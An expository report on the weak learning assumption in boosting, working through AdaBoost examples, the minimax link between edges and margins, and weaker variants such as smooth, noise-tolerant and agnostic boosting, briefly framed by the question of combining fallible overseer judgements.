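# The weak learning assumption in boosting, and whether an AI overseer could satisfy it

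## What is a weak learner, and how does boosting use one?

Boosting is a machine learning method that combines many inaccurate prediction rules into one accurate rule. It starts from a weak learner, a procedure that takes a set of examples and returns a rule slightly better than guessing. Boosting runs this procedure repeatedly, each time putting more weight on the examples that the last rule got wrong, and then combines all the rules by a vote. The weak learning assumption is that the weak learner beats chance every time. If it does, the vote can become as accurate as desired on the training examples. The assumption is stronger than it seems, because the boosting algorithm chooses the data on which the learner has to succeed.

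Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduce the idea with a gambler who wants a computer program to pick winning horses. The expert he consults cannot state a general betting strategy, but when shown the results of a particular set of races, the expert can easily offer a rule of thumb, such as backing the horse with the most favoured odds. Such a rule is crude but probably does a little better than random guessing. A boosting algorithm decides which races to show the expert next and how to combine the expert's rules of thumb.

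### Rules, weighted error and edge

A labelled example is an input together with its correct answer, called its label. The input might be an email, labelled +1 if it is spam and −1 otherwise. A rule (a "hypothesis" in most of the literature) is any function that takes an input and returns +1 or −1. For instance, a rule might return +1 if the email mentions a lottery and −1 otherwise.

A distribution assigns a non-negative weight to each input, and the weights sum to 1. A rule's weighted error on that distribution is the total weight of the inputs it gets wrong. If ten emails weigh 1/10 each and a rule is wrong on three, its weighted error is 0.3. Changing the weights can change the error even if the rule's answers stay the same.

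The edge, γ, is the amount by which the weighted error falls below one half, so an error of 0.3 is an edge of 0.2. A coin flip has an expected error of 1/2 on every distribution and therefore no edge. Because the edge is measured against a coin flip rather than the best constant guess, the rule "everything is spam" has an edge of 0.4 when nine tenths of the weight lies on spam. Its edge falls to zero when spam and non-spam have equal weight.

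A weak learner is a procedure that, given labelled examples from any distribution, returns a rule with edge at least γ on that distribution. Larsen and Ritzert (2022) give the full definition in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*. There must be a fixed number of examples m₀ and a fixed failure probability δ₀ below 1 such that, for every distribution and every true labelling in the class under study, the procedure, given m₀ random labelled examples, returns a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ with probability at least 1 − δ₀. A strong learner must reach any target error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however small ε and δ are, once it has enough examples.

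The guarantee applies to the learner, not to any single rule it returns. The learner may return a different rule for each distribution, and a rule that works on one distribution may be useless on the others. A single rule with an edge on every distribution would have to be right on every input, since a distribution can put all its weight on one input.

### The question and its answer

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, showed that weak and strong learnability are equivalent, so a weak learner for a problem guarantees that a strong one exists. He credits Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant with the notion of weak learning and with the question of whether the two are equivalent, which they left open. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant had shown that for some classes of problem, under standard cryptographic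 assumptions, no efficient procedure gains even a slight advantage over guessing. Yoav Freund's *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* later reduced the number of rules to the smallest possible, and Freund and Schapire then produced AdaBoost, which *Explaining AdaBoost* describes as the first practical boosting algorithm.

The answer was not obvious, because the most natural method fails. Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a class project, considered running the weak learner many times on the same distribution and taking a majority vote. In his counterexample, inputs have five bits and are positive whenever the first bit is 1. Among the positive inputs, 10111 has weight 0.51, 11011 and 11101 have 0.24 each, and 11110 has 0.01. The learner starts with a rule requiring all five bits to be 1, drops a requirement whenever a positive example violates it, and stops once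 the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positives. On a typical run, the first positive example is 10111, so the learner drops the requirement on the second bit. The rule then accepts 51% of the positives, and the learner stops. Almost no run drops the requirement on the fifth bit, so the majority rejects 11110 however many runs are included, leaving an error of 1% on the positives.

Schapire's solution was to change the data between runs. The learner first returns a rule h₁ on the original distribution. The algorithm then builds a second distribution on which h₁ is right half the time, so the learner's next rule, h₂, has to capture something h₁ missed. The third distribution contains only inputs on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, and the learner returns h₃ on it. If each rule has error at most a on its own distribution, the majority vote of the three has error at most 3a² − 2a³ on the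 original one. An error of 0.4 becomes 0.352. This gain is small, but the algorithm can apply the same construction to the improved rules, and repeat this until the error is as low as desired. The expression 3a² − 2a³ is also the probability that at least two of three independent judges err when each errs with probability a. Choosing the distributions this way gives the same error bound as independence would, without assuming that the rules are independent.

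### AdaBoost, step by step

AdaBoost replaces Schapire's nested groups of three rules with a single sequence of rounds. Its predecessor, Freund's boost-by-majority, required the edge γ in advance, which nobody knows in practice. AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", instead measures each rule's error as the rule arrives and adapts to it.

The algorithm takes m labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m) and gives each one the weight D₁(i) = 1/m. On each round t, from 1 to T, it does the following.

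1. It calls the weak learner on the distribution D_t and receives a rule h_t. Some learners can use the weights directly. For the others the algorithm draws a fresh sample in which heavier examples turn up more often.
2. It computes the weighted error ε_t, the sum of D_t(i) over the examples that h_t gets wrong.
3. It gives the rule a vote weight, α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t).
4. It multiplies the weight of each example that h_t got wrong by e^{α_t}, multiplies the weight of each example that h_t got right by e^{−α_t}, and divides everything by the total, Z_t, so that the new weights D_{t+1} again sum to 1.

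After T rounds the final rule adds up α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x) and answers with the sign of the sum. The vote weight does what one would want. An error of 0.1 earns a weight of about 1.10, an error of 0.45 earns 0.10, and an error of exactly 1/2 earns nothing. If a rule is wrong more than half the time, its weight turns negative and the algorithm counts its vote in reverse. This is possible only because the algorithm holds the correct labels and can see that the rule is bad. (Freund and Schapire's original version has labels 0 and 1 and vote weights twice as large. Doubling every weight leaves the outcome of the vote unchanged.)

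Suppose the first round of boosting starts with ten examples, each with weight 1/10, and the first rule is wrong on three of them. The error is 0.3, the edge is 0.2, and the rule's vote weight is ½ ln(7/3), about 0.424. Boosting multiplies the weight of each wrong example by 1.528, giving 0.153, and divides the weight of each right one by the same factor, giving 0.065. The weights now add up to 0.917, and dividing by that total gives 1/6 for each of the three wrong examples and 1/14 for each of the seven right ones.

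The three wrong examples now have a total weight of 1/2, and so do the seven right ones, so the first rule has a weighted error of exactly 1/2 on the new distribution. The same happens for any ε. Before the division, the wrong examples have total weight ε·e^α and the right ones (1 − ε)·e^{−α}, and with AdaBoost's choice of α both equal √(ε(1 − ε)). As Freund and Schapire note, the update exactly removes the advantage of the last rule. The learner must then beat chance on this new distribution. If it returns the same rule again, that rule has no edge and adds nothing to the vote.

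Suppose the procedure runs for two more rounds. The second rule is right on the three hard examples and wrong on three of the other seven, so its error is 3/14 and its vote weight is about 0.650. The third rule is wrong only on the four examples that both earlier rules got right. Those examples now weigh 1/22 each, so the rule's error is 4/22 and its vote weight is about 0.752.

| Examples | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Weight in round 3 | Rule that errs | Weighted vote for the correct answer |
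|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/10 | 1/6 | 7/66 | first | +0.98 |
| 4 to 6 | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/6 | second | +0.53 |
| 7 to 10 | 1/10 | 1/14 | 1/22 | third | +0.32 |

Under the original equal weights, these rules have errors of 30%, 30% and 40%, and their weighted vote is right on all ten examples. The third rule has the highest of these errors but gets the largest vote, because AdaBoost sets each rule's vote by its error on the distribution from its own round.

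### What the training-error bound covers

Write f(x) for the weighted sum of votes. Applying the update T times leaves example i with the weight e^{−y_i f(x_i)} divided by m·Z₁·…·Z_T. The weights sum to 1, so the product Z₁·…·Z_T must equal the average of e^{−y_i f(x_i)} over the m examples. Every example that the final vote gets wrong contributes at least 1 to that average. The share of wrong examples therefore cannot exceed the product, and since each Z_t equals 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)), which is √(1 − 4γ_t²), the result is

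training error ≤ ∏ √(1 − 4γ_t²) ≤ exp(−2 Σ γ_t²).

With the same edge γ on every round, the right-hand side is exp(−2Tγ²). Freund and Schapire note that this is a form of the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that most of T independent tosses of a biased coin go against the bias. With 1,000 training examples and an edge of 0.1, the bound falls below one in a thousand after 346 rounds, so the vote makes no training mistakes. With an edge of 0.01, the same guarantee takes 34,539 rounds. A tiny edge is enough in principle, but the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the edge.

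The training error on the left of the inequality is an average over the original examples with their starting weights, while each γ_t on the right is an edge on D_t, the distribution that AdaBoost built for round t. The theorem uses the learner's performance only on those T distributions. They depend on the learner's own mistakes, so nobody can list them beforehand. The usual way to guarantee the edges in advance is therefore to assume one fixed γ above 0 for all distributions (the every-distribution assumption).

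The bound is weak when the edges shrink. *Weak Learning, Boosting, and the AdaBoost algorithm*, a tutorial post with working code, reports a twenty-round run on 1994 US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The weak learner picks the best single-feature threshold. Its weighted error is 0.199 in the first round, 0.392 in the fifth, and between 0.43 and 0.51 from the sixth round on. Putting these errors into the formula gives a bound of about 0.60, three times the error of the first rule on its own, and the first five rounds supply roughly nine tenths of Σγ_t². A hundred rounds barely improved the result, and the post concludes that single-feature thresholds are not a weak learner for this dataset. They beat chance comfortably on the original data, but by much less, if at all, after several rounds of reweighting.

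Boosting must also generalize from training examples to new ones. Freund and Schapire bound the error on new inputs from the same source by keeping the rules simple and limiting the number of rounds. In *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023), Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert construct a weak learner that has its full edge on every distribution AdaBoost gives it but is wrong slightly more than half the time on a small set of inputs outside the training sample. With this learner, AdaBoost needs more examples than the best possible algorithm, by at least a logarithmic factor. Even a good bound on new inputs covers only the average error over the natural distribution, so it doesn't establish what the vote does on any particular input.

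An overseer is the human, AI system or group that judges another system's outputs, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run. Overseers make mistakes, and their verdicts become harder to trust as AI systems take on work that few people can check. One might hope that boosting could combine many barely useful judgements into a dependable one, especially when the overseer is an AI system that can easily make more judgements. Reliability amplification, a proposal for combining several fallible agents into a system that fails less often, has the same goal but uses a different method.

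## Why must the learner beat chance on every reweighting?

With its quantifiers in order, the every-distribution assumption is:

*There is a γ > 0 such that, for every distribution D over the inputs, the learner returns a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ on D.*

γ comes first, so one number has to serve for every D. The rule comes last, so it may change with D. A good average score establishes something much weaker, which concerns only the natural distribution D₀, the one the inputs actually come from:

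*There is a γ > 0 such that the learner returns a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ on D₀.*

A rule that is right on 90 of 100 equally weighted emails has an edge of 0.4 on D₀. If all the weight moves to the ten emails it gets wrong, its error becomes 1. The assumption requires that the learner can then return another rule that beats chance on those ten, and likewise for any other ten emails.

One could also let γ depend on D, so that every distribution allows some edge, but possibly a tiny one. On a fixed, finite set of inputs this changes nothing, because the edge of the best available rule varies continuously with the weights and so has a smallest value, which is still above zero. Whether γ can depend on D does matter when the inputs get longer. Schapire lets the edge shrink with the length of the inputs and the size of the true labelling rule, but no faster than one over a fixed polynomial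 in those sizes, and never with the distribution. Since the number of boosting rounds grows with the inverse square of the edge, an edge of 1/n takes on the order of n² rounds, while an edge of 1/2ⁿ takes on the order of 4ⁿ, which is too many to run when n is large.

Because weak and strong learning are equivalent, finding an efficient procedure that gets 51% right on every distribution is enough to show that a class of problems is learnable to any accuracy. It also follows that if no efficient procedure can reach 99.9%, then on some distribution none can do even slightly better than guessing.

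### An edge on one distribution is not enough

Kearns's class project gave a deliberately lopsided example in which a learner beats chance on every allowed distribution, but no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy. Let N be the product of two large primes. The task is to tell whether a number leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by N. This is easy for anyone who knows the two primes. Without them, according to a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient procedure does noticeably better than a coin flip on a suitable collection of such numbers. Kearns added two special inputs, one always positive and one always negative, and allowed only distributions that give these two 1% of the weight. A learner that memorizes the special inputs and flips a coin on everything else is right 50.5% of the time, so it has an edge of 0.005 on every allowed distribution.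 To reach 51%, it would have to be right on 50.5% of the hard numbers, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. The whole edge comes from the two special inputs, so it disappears on a distribution that leaves them out.

Monotone Boolean functions are a more natural example. A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and answers 0 or 1, and it is monotone if changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. Most voting procedures are monotone if each bit records whether a member voted in favour, because one more vote in favour should never defeat the motion. Schapire reports that Kearns and Valiant proved monotone Boolean functions weakly but not strongly learnable under the uniform distribution, which gives each of the 2ⁿ strings the same weight.

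*On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*, by Blum, Burch and Langford, shows that when all strings are equally likely, a learner can get an edge on a monotone function by choosing among three rules: always answer 1, always answer 0, or answer 1 when at least half of the bits are 1. If the function answers 1 on clearly more than half of the strings, the first rule has an edge, and if it answers 0 on clearly more than half, the second does. If the function is close to balanced, consider the share of strings with exactly k ones on which it answers 1. This share never falls as k grows, because extra ones can only change the function's answer from 0 to 1, and a classical theorem in combinatorics gives a minimum rate at which the share must rise. The function therefore answers 1 more often on strings with many ones than on strings with few, so the third rule beats chance.

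Blum and colleagues prove that the best of the three rules has an error of at most 1/2 − 0.04/√n. The learner counts how many of its sample labels are 1, without looking at the strings. With 100 bits the guaranteed error is 49.6%, which is poor but still counts as weak learning, because the edge over chance shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in n. They conjectured that the worst balanced function for the majority rule is the one that copies a single bit. The rule's error on that function is about 1/2 − 0.4/√n, or 46% with 100 bits. *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions Under the Uniform Distribution* later proved the conjecture.

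Strong learning fails because monotonicity doesn't constrain strings that have the same number of ones, since changing zeros to ones can't turn one such string into another. Consider a function on 100-bit strings that answers 0 when fewer than 50 bits are 1, answers 1 when more than 50 are, and follows a separate coin flip for each string with exactly 50. The function is monotone however the coins land. Strings with exactly 50 ones make up about 8% of the total, and there are roughly 10²⁹ of them. A billion labelled examples reveal almost none of the coin flips, so the learner has to guess the rest and its error stays near 4%. For n bits the unavoidable error is about 0.4/√n, whereas a strong learner has to reach any target error with a polynomial number of examples.

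In the same construction, the edge vanishes on the distribution that spreads its weight evenly over the strings with exactly 50 ones. The majority rule scores about 96% on the natural distribution, but no learner with a feasible number of examples beats guessing on this one. Kearns confirms in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* that monotone functions are not weakly learnable under arbitrary distributions, so the example does not conflict with Schapire's theorem.

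Other monotone functions are much harder to learn. Blum and colleagues proved that no procedure that asks a polynomial number of questions can guarantee an error more than about (log n)/√n below 1/2, even with unlimited computing time and a free choice of which strings to see labeled. Their hard functions use many small, randomly chosen groups of bits and output 1 whenever all the bits in at least one group are 1. Each group has about log₂(3sn) bits, where s is the number of questions. After s questions the learner has identified at most s groups, and a new random string rarely has all 1s in any of those, so for nearly every new string the chance of a 1 is still close to one half. The learner has a guaranteed edge on the natural distribution, but no method can raise it by more than a factor of about log n.

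### More runs on the same data

Kearns's number-theory example shows that any proof that weak learning implies strong learning must use the edge on distributions other than the natural one, because the claim is false with the natural one alone. The example does not show that the algorithm has to change the data, a point Kearns credits to J. Killian, because a simple majority vote over many runs on the original data might still always work for a learner that meets the full assumption. Kearns's counterexample with five-bit strings, described in the previous section, rules this out. Its learner meets the full assumption, but the majority still rejects the string 11110, which has 1% of the positive weight.

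That learner needs a different distribution, one that gives the four positive strings 10111, 11011, 11101 and 11110 a weight of 1/4 each. A rule that has dropped one requirement accepts only one of the four, and a rule that has dropped two accepts exactly half. The learner stops only when its rule accepts noticeably more than half, so it has to drop three. There are four such rules, each rejecting a different string, and repeated runs return them about equally often. About three quarters of the returned rules accept any given string, so their majority vote accepts all four.

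Kearns concludes from monotone functions that no efficient method can turn every weak learner into a strong one while calling it only on the original distribution. Under a fixed distribution, averaging can still solve a different task, which is to label a large batch of random strings that are all promised to have the same label. Applying a weak rule to each string and taking the majority answer identifies that label with high probability, because the rule's small advantage adds up over independent draws. (The rule needs a slight advantage on positive and negative strings separately, which Kearns's definition provides.) Under the uniform distribution, a learner can therefore classify large batches of strings accurately, but single strings only slightly better than chance.

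### The assumption as a statement about votes

A theorem about games shows exactly how strong the every-distribution assumption is. Suppose we have m inputs, each with a correct answer, and all the rules the learner might return. Only finitely many of these rules differ on the m inputs, since there are at most 2^m patterns of answers. Let A_ij be +1 if rule j is right on input i and −1 if it is wrong.

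A distribution gives input i the weight d_i. The score of rule j on it is Σ_i d_i A_ij, the weight it gets right minus the weight it gets wrong, which equals 1 minus twice its error. An error of at most 1/2 − γ is therefore the same as a score of at least 2γ, and the assumption becomes

min over d, max over j, of Σ_i d_i A_ij ≥ 2γ.

A vote gives rule j a non-negative weight w_j, and the weights sum to 1. Its margin on input i is the weight of the correct votes minus the weight of the wrong ones, Σ_j w_j A_ij. Some vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every input exactly when

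max over w, min over i, of Σ_j w_j A_ij ≥ 2γ.

The two left-hand sides are equal. To see why, imagine a game in which one player picks an input i, the other picks a rule j, and the first pays the second A_ij. Each player may choose at random, the first with probabilities d and the second with probabilities w, so the average payment is Σ_i Σ_j d_i A_ij w_j. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

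min over d, max over w, of Σ_i Σ_j d_i A_ij w_j = max over w, min over d, of Σ_i Σ_j d_i A_ij w_j.

In other words, it makes no difference which player announces their probabilities first. Zhang and Sullivant (2021), in *More on weak learnability; Margin-based generalization bounds*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who must announce a definite move always loses, but announcing a probability of one third for each move does no harm, because no reply gives the opponent an advantage.

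The last step is to simplify the two inner choices. On the left, d is fixed when the second player chooses w. The payment is a weighted average of the rules' scores, which can't exceed the best single score, so the maximum over w equals the maximum over single rules j. On the right, w is fixed when the first player chooses d. The payment is a weighted average of the margins, which can't be below the smallest margin, so the minimum over d equals the minimum over single inputs i. The left side is therefore the best score on the worst distribution, and the right side is the smallest margin of the best vote, which completes the proof.

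One direction of the equivalence follows from averaging. If a vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every input, then its average margin under any distribution is also at least 2γ. That average is a weighted average of the individual rules' scores under the same distribution, so at least one rule must score 2γ or more. The converse requires von Neumann's minimax theorem, which shows that if some rule scores at least 2γ under each distribution, then a single vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every input.

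A margin of at least 2γ means that at least 1/2 + γ of the vote weight is on the correct side, so the theorem can be restated in terms of probability. Suppose that for every distribution over the inputs, some rule is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. Then there is one fixed distribution over the rules such that, on every input, a rule drawn from it is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. With an edge γ of 0.01, at least 51% of the vote is correct on every input.

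Shalev-Shwartz and Singer (2010), in *On the equivalence of weak learnability and linear separability*, credit Freund and Schapire with first drawing this connection, in 1996. "Linear separability" describes the same vote geometrically. If the rules' answers on an input are the coordinates of a point, the vote weights define a flat surface that separates every positive input from every negative one.

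Papers scale γ differently, which makes their results look inconsistent. Suppose the error on the worst distribution is 0.4, so the best vote has a smallest margin of 0.2. This report, Zhang and Sullivant, and Kakade's lecture notes *Boosting* all use a convention in which γ is 0.1 and the margin is 2γ. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer set γ equal to the margin, so their γ is 0.2. Hsu (2020), in notes also titled *Boosting*, uses 0.2 too but writes it θ.

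The papers also differ in how they treat a rule that is reliably wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer take the absolute value of each score, so such a rule counts as useful and may get a negative weight in the vote. Kakade gets the same effect by assuming that the opposite of every available rule is also available.

### Three rules and a fourth input

The smallest interesting case has three inputs and three rules, each wrong on a different input. When the inputs have equal weight, every rule has an error of 1/3 and an edge of 1/6. Any other distribution gives some input a weight below 1/3, and the rule that errs only there has an edge above 1/6. The best rule's edge is therefore never below 1/6. In an equal vote, each input gets two correct votes and one wrong one, a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is twice 1/6 as the theorem requires. No other vote does better, because unequal voting weights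 give some rule more than 1/3 of the vote, and the margin on the input it gets wrong falls below 1/3.

Now add a fourth input that all three rules get wrong.

| Input | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Margin of the equal vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | 1/3 |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | 1/3 |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | −1 |

If the fourth input is rare, with a natural weight of 0.01 against 0.33 for each of the others, each rule has an error of 0.34, an edge of 0.16, and the equal vote is still right 99% of the time. But every rule has an error of 1 on a distribution that puts all its weight on the fourth input. If the fourth input has weight q and the other three share the rest equally, each rule's error is 1/3 + 2q/3, which reaches one half, leaving no edge, at q = 1/4.

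AdaBoost moves towards that distribution by itself. Suppose the learner always returns the best of the three rules, and AdaBoost starts from the natural weights, which in practice means a hundred training examples with 33 copies of each common input and one copy of the rare one.

| Round | Weight of the fourth input | Edge of the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.235 |
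| 3 | 0.028 | 0.302 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.127 | 0.170 |
| 6 | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 0.232 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.247 | 0.005 |

The edge rises for the first few rounds, but every rule the learner returns is wrong on the fourth input, so that input's weight increases each time. The weights approach 1/4 on each of the four inputs, and at those weights each rule has an error of exactly 1/2. Reversing a rule's vote would not help there, since the reversed rule would also have an error of 1/2. Further rounds do not change the combined vote, which is still right on the three common inputs and wrong on the rare fourth one.

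### What is left for boosting to do

Kakade introduces the equivalence by warning that the weak learning assumption is "considerably stronger" than it first appears. Assuming an edge on every distribution means assuming that some weighted vote over the available rules gives the right answer on every input. If no such vote exists, some distribution leaves every rule without an edge, and no amount of reweighting or extra rounds will make the combination perfect. Zhang and Sullivant describe the equivalence as a statement about how much the collection of rules can express.

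The minimax proof shows only that the vote exists, so boosting still solves a real problem by finding one. Hsu notes that someone who could list all the rules could find the weights by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. The list is usually far too long. For strings of 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules of the kind Kearns used, which accept a string if certain chosen bits are all 1. Boosting does not need the list, because it calls the learner on one distribution at a time, and the number of calls does not depend on the list's length. The learner has to find a good rule for each distribution.

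Labelling mistakes can break the assumption even when the rules are excellent. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer consider a dataset that some vote separates with a large margin, except that one input appears twice with opposite labels. If each copy has weight 1/2, every rule has an edge of exactly zero, even one that gives the true answer for every input. This is because a rule gives both copies the same answer, so it is right on one and wrong on the other. They call the assumption unrealistic because a single labelling mistake is enough to violate it, however many correct examples the dataset contains.

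## How far can the assumption be weakened?

The full assumption is equivalent to the existence of a vote that is right on every input, so any weaker version can't guarantee such a vote. How much weaker the guarantee becomes depends on which distributions the weaker version leaves out.

### The distributions in the run

The weak learning assumption need not cover distributions that boosting never uses. Alon, Gonen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Simple Learners*, require an edge only on distributions over the training examples, rather than over all possible inputs, and note that this is enough for the result to generalize. Brukhim, Daniely and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Boosting*, call the version over all inputs impractical because it is so hard to check, whereas an edge on the training examples can be checked during learning.

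AdaBoost's error bound needs even less, only the edges on the T distributions of a single run, but those distributions depend on the learner's own mistakes. In the earlier run with ten examples, the first rule was wrong on three. There are 120 possible sets of three mistakes, and each leads to a different second distribution. A guarantee made before the run would have to cover all 120 for the second round and everything that could follow from them for the third, so it is simpler to guarantee an edge on every distribution over the examples.

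Good edges in the early rounds don't guarantee that the training error will reach zero either. In the four-input example, where all three rules are wrong on one rare input, the edge falls almost to zero after a few good rounds. The bound on the training error computed from that run's edges never falls below 0.55, although the vote is wrong on only 1% of the examples.

### A cap on the weight of each example

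The edge disappears in that example because AdaBoost moves a quarter of the weight to an input that started with a hundredth of it. Smooth boosting prevents this by capping the weight of each of the m examples at 1/(κm), where κ is a chosen share. This cap is 1/κ times an example's starting weight. Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, gives a boosting algorithm that generates only distributions within this cap.

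With κ = 5% and 1,000 examples, the cap is 0.02, twenty times the starting weight of 0.001. The most concentrated distributions under this cap spread their weight evenly over 50 examples, and every other smooth distribution is a mixture of these. The learner therefore has to beat chance on any set of 50 examples, including the hardest 50, and on any mixture of such sets, but not on a set of only ten.

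Under this weaker assumption, the vote may be wrong on up to about 5% of the examples. This follows from a capped version of the minimax equivalence that Shalev-Shwartz and Singer prove. If every smooth distribution has some rule with an edge of at least γ, then some vote has an average margin of at least 2γ on its 50 worst examples. The best of those 50 must have a margin of at least 2γ, and the other 950 examples do at least as well, so the vote is right on at least 951 examples. When κ is 1/m, the cap has no effect and the full assumption returns. When κ is 1, only the original distribution remains, and no vote has a higher average margin than the best single rule.

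The four-input example, with its 100 training examples, shows the trade-off.

| Share κ | Most weight the rare input can have | Edge on the worst smooth distribution | Mistakes the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.133 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.100 | 9 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.033 | 4 |
| 4% | 0.25 | 0 | no guarantee |

The vote makes one mistake, so the guarantee at κ = 5% is fairly close to the true error. Lowering κ makes the guarantee stricter but shrinks the edge, which disappears at 4%. To get the error down to 0.1%, a learner would need an edge on every subset containing a thousandth of the data.

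The cap also limits the damage from corrupted examples. Servedio considers malicious noise, in which an adversary can replace a small share of the examples with anything. If 1% of the examples are corrupt and κ is 5%, they get at most 20% of the weight under the cap, while AdaBoost has no such limit. Servedio used the smooth booster to build learners that tolerate relatively high rates of malicious noise.

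The guarantee is still an average over the examples, so all the mistakes may fall on one kind of input. An error rate of one in twenty is enough for someone searching for a bad input to find one.

### Random labels in part of the data

A cap does not help if the hard part of the data is large. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, study a forecaster that sees an input, states a probability p that the answer is 1, and then learns the answer Y, which is 0 or 1. They measure its performance with the Brier score, the average of (Y − p)². Lower is better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25.

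In one of their test streams, each label follows a noisy linear rule with probability 0.65 and is a coin flip with probability 0.35. A distribution that spreads its weight evenly over the coin-flip rounds is smooth for any κ up to about 35%, and almost certainly no rule has much of an edge on it, so the smooth condition fails. A weighted sum of the rules is still informative, because it fits the other 65% of the rounds. Online gradient boosting, a method that aims to match the best weighted sum, had a Brier score of 0.193 after 3,000 rounds. Three boosters that depend on an edge scored 0.247, 0.271 and 0.296, so two of them did worse than always predicting 50%, which scores 0.25.

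Noarov and Roth also give an exact construction with 1,000 rounds and two rules that are both right on 900 of them. The first rule is right on half of the remaining 100 rounds, and the second is right on the other half. If all the weight is on those 100 rounds, each rule has an error of exactly 1/2, so the smooth condition fails for every κ up to 10%. The average of the two rules gives a confident and correct forecast on 900 rounds and 50% on the other 100. Its Brier score is still good, at 0.025, but its forecasts on those 100 rounds give no information about the answers.

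The edge condition can also hold when the average score is poor, so a good average score is not simply a weaker version of that condition. In another stream, all 100 rules are correct on half of the rounds, and exactly 58 are correct on each of the others. An equal vote is always correct, and under every distribution over the rounds some rule has an edge of at least 0.08. But the average of the rules' answers has size 1 on the easy rounds and only 0.16 on the others. No rescaling brings both sizes close to 1, and Noarov and Roth prove that any weighted sum of the rules has a Brier score of at least 0.086.

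Their own algorithm, the Defensive Booster, has both guarantees. Its Brier score is close to that of the best weighted sum on any sequence, and its error falls to about κ if the smooth condition holds. It chooses each p so that the forecast errors, Y − p, stay nearly uncorrelated with every rule. This means that no rule has much of an edge when each round is weighted by |Y − p|, the chance that a guess drawn from the forecast is wrong. The average weight is the forecaster's error rate, so if the error stayed above κ, the weights would form a smooth distribution on which every rule is close to useless, which the smooth condition rules out.

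This method doesn't require anyone to guarantee an edge in advance. Either the forecasts become accurate, or the mistakes show on which rounds the condition failed. But the method needs the correct answer after every round. On the random-label stream it scored 0.197, close to gradient boosting. On the stream with the perfect vote, its thresholded forecasts were wrong 0.26% of the time, against 3.3% for gradient boosting.

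### Mislabelled examples and soft margins

Shalev-Shwartz and Singer use a cap mainly to deal with labelling mistakes. In their example, one input appears twice with opposite labels. Capping each copy's weight at 1/k, with k greater than 2, prevents a distribution from putting half its weight on each.

They also work out how large k has to be. Suppose that some vote has a margin of at least 0.2 on all but ten of 1,000 examples. In the worst case, the k examples with the lowest margins are those ten, at −1, and k − 10 others at 0.2. Their average margin is at least 0.1, half the original margin, when k is at least 120. With k = 120, the best vote under the cap therefore has a margin of at least 0.1 on 880 examples, so ten bad labels leave 120 examples outside the guarantee.

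Capped weights turn out to be the same relaxation as the soft margin, which lets some examples fall short at a price. One chooses a target margin θ and subtracts a penalty for every example that misses it:

θ − (1/k) · Σᵢ max(0, θ − marginᵢ).

The maximum of this expression over θ is the average of the k smallest margins. In the four-input example with k = 5 and θ = 1/3, only the rare input falls short of the target, by 4/3, so the expression equals 1/3 − 4/15 = 1/15. This is twice the edge of 0.033 in the table. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer extend this to a family of relaxations that replace the fixed cap with a penalty on concentrated distributions. Their algorithm gets within ε of the best possible value after at most 32 ln(m)/ε² rounds, or about 22,100 rounds for m = 1,000 examples and ε = 0.1.

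None of this recovers the true labels. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) consider noise that flips each label with a fixed probability, the noise rate. They show that boosting can bring the error arbitrarily close to the noise rate, so with 10% of the labels flipped, the error stays near 10%. They also prove that no efficient booster that uses only the learner's outputs can do better, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography). If the learner meets a condition slightly stricter than ordinary weak learning, their algorithm can reach arbitrarily high accuracy despite the noise.

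### Competing with the best available rule

Sometimes the rules are too simple for any vote among them to be perfect. Agnostic boosting allows for this by measuring success against the best rule in a fixed class.

Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on 2% of the examples, and on every distribution the learner returns a rule whose error is at most 0.1 above the best in the class. Under a cap with share κ, the best rule's mistakes can have at most 0.02/κ of the weight, so the learner's error is at most 0.02/κ + 0.1. This bound is below one half, and so guarantees an edge, only when κ is above 5%. A smooth booster can therefore get the error down to about 5%, compared with 2% for the best rule. Gavinsky (2003), in *Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning*, proves a lower bound on the error that boosting can reach in the agnostic setting and gives an algorithm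 that matches it up to a constant factor.

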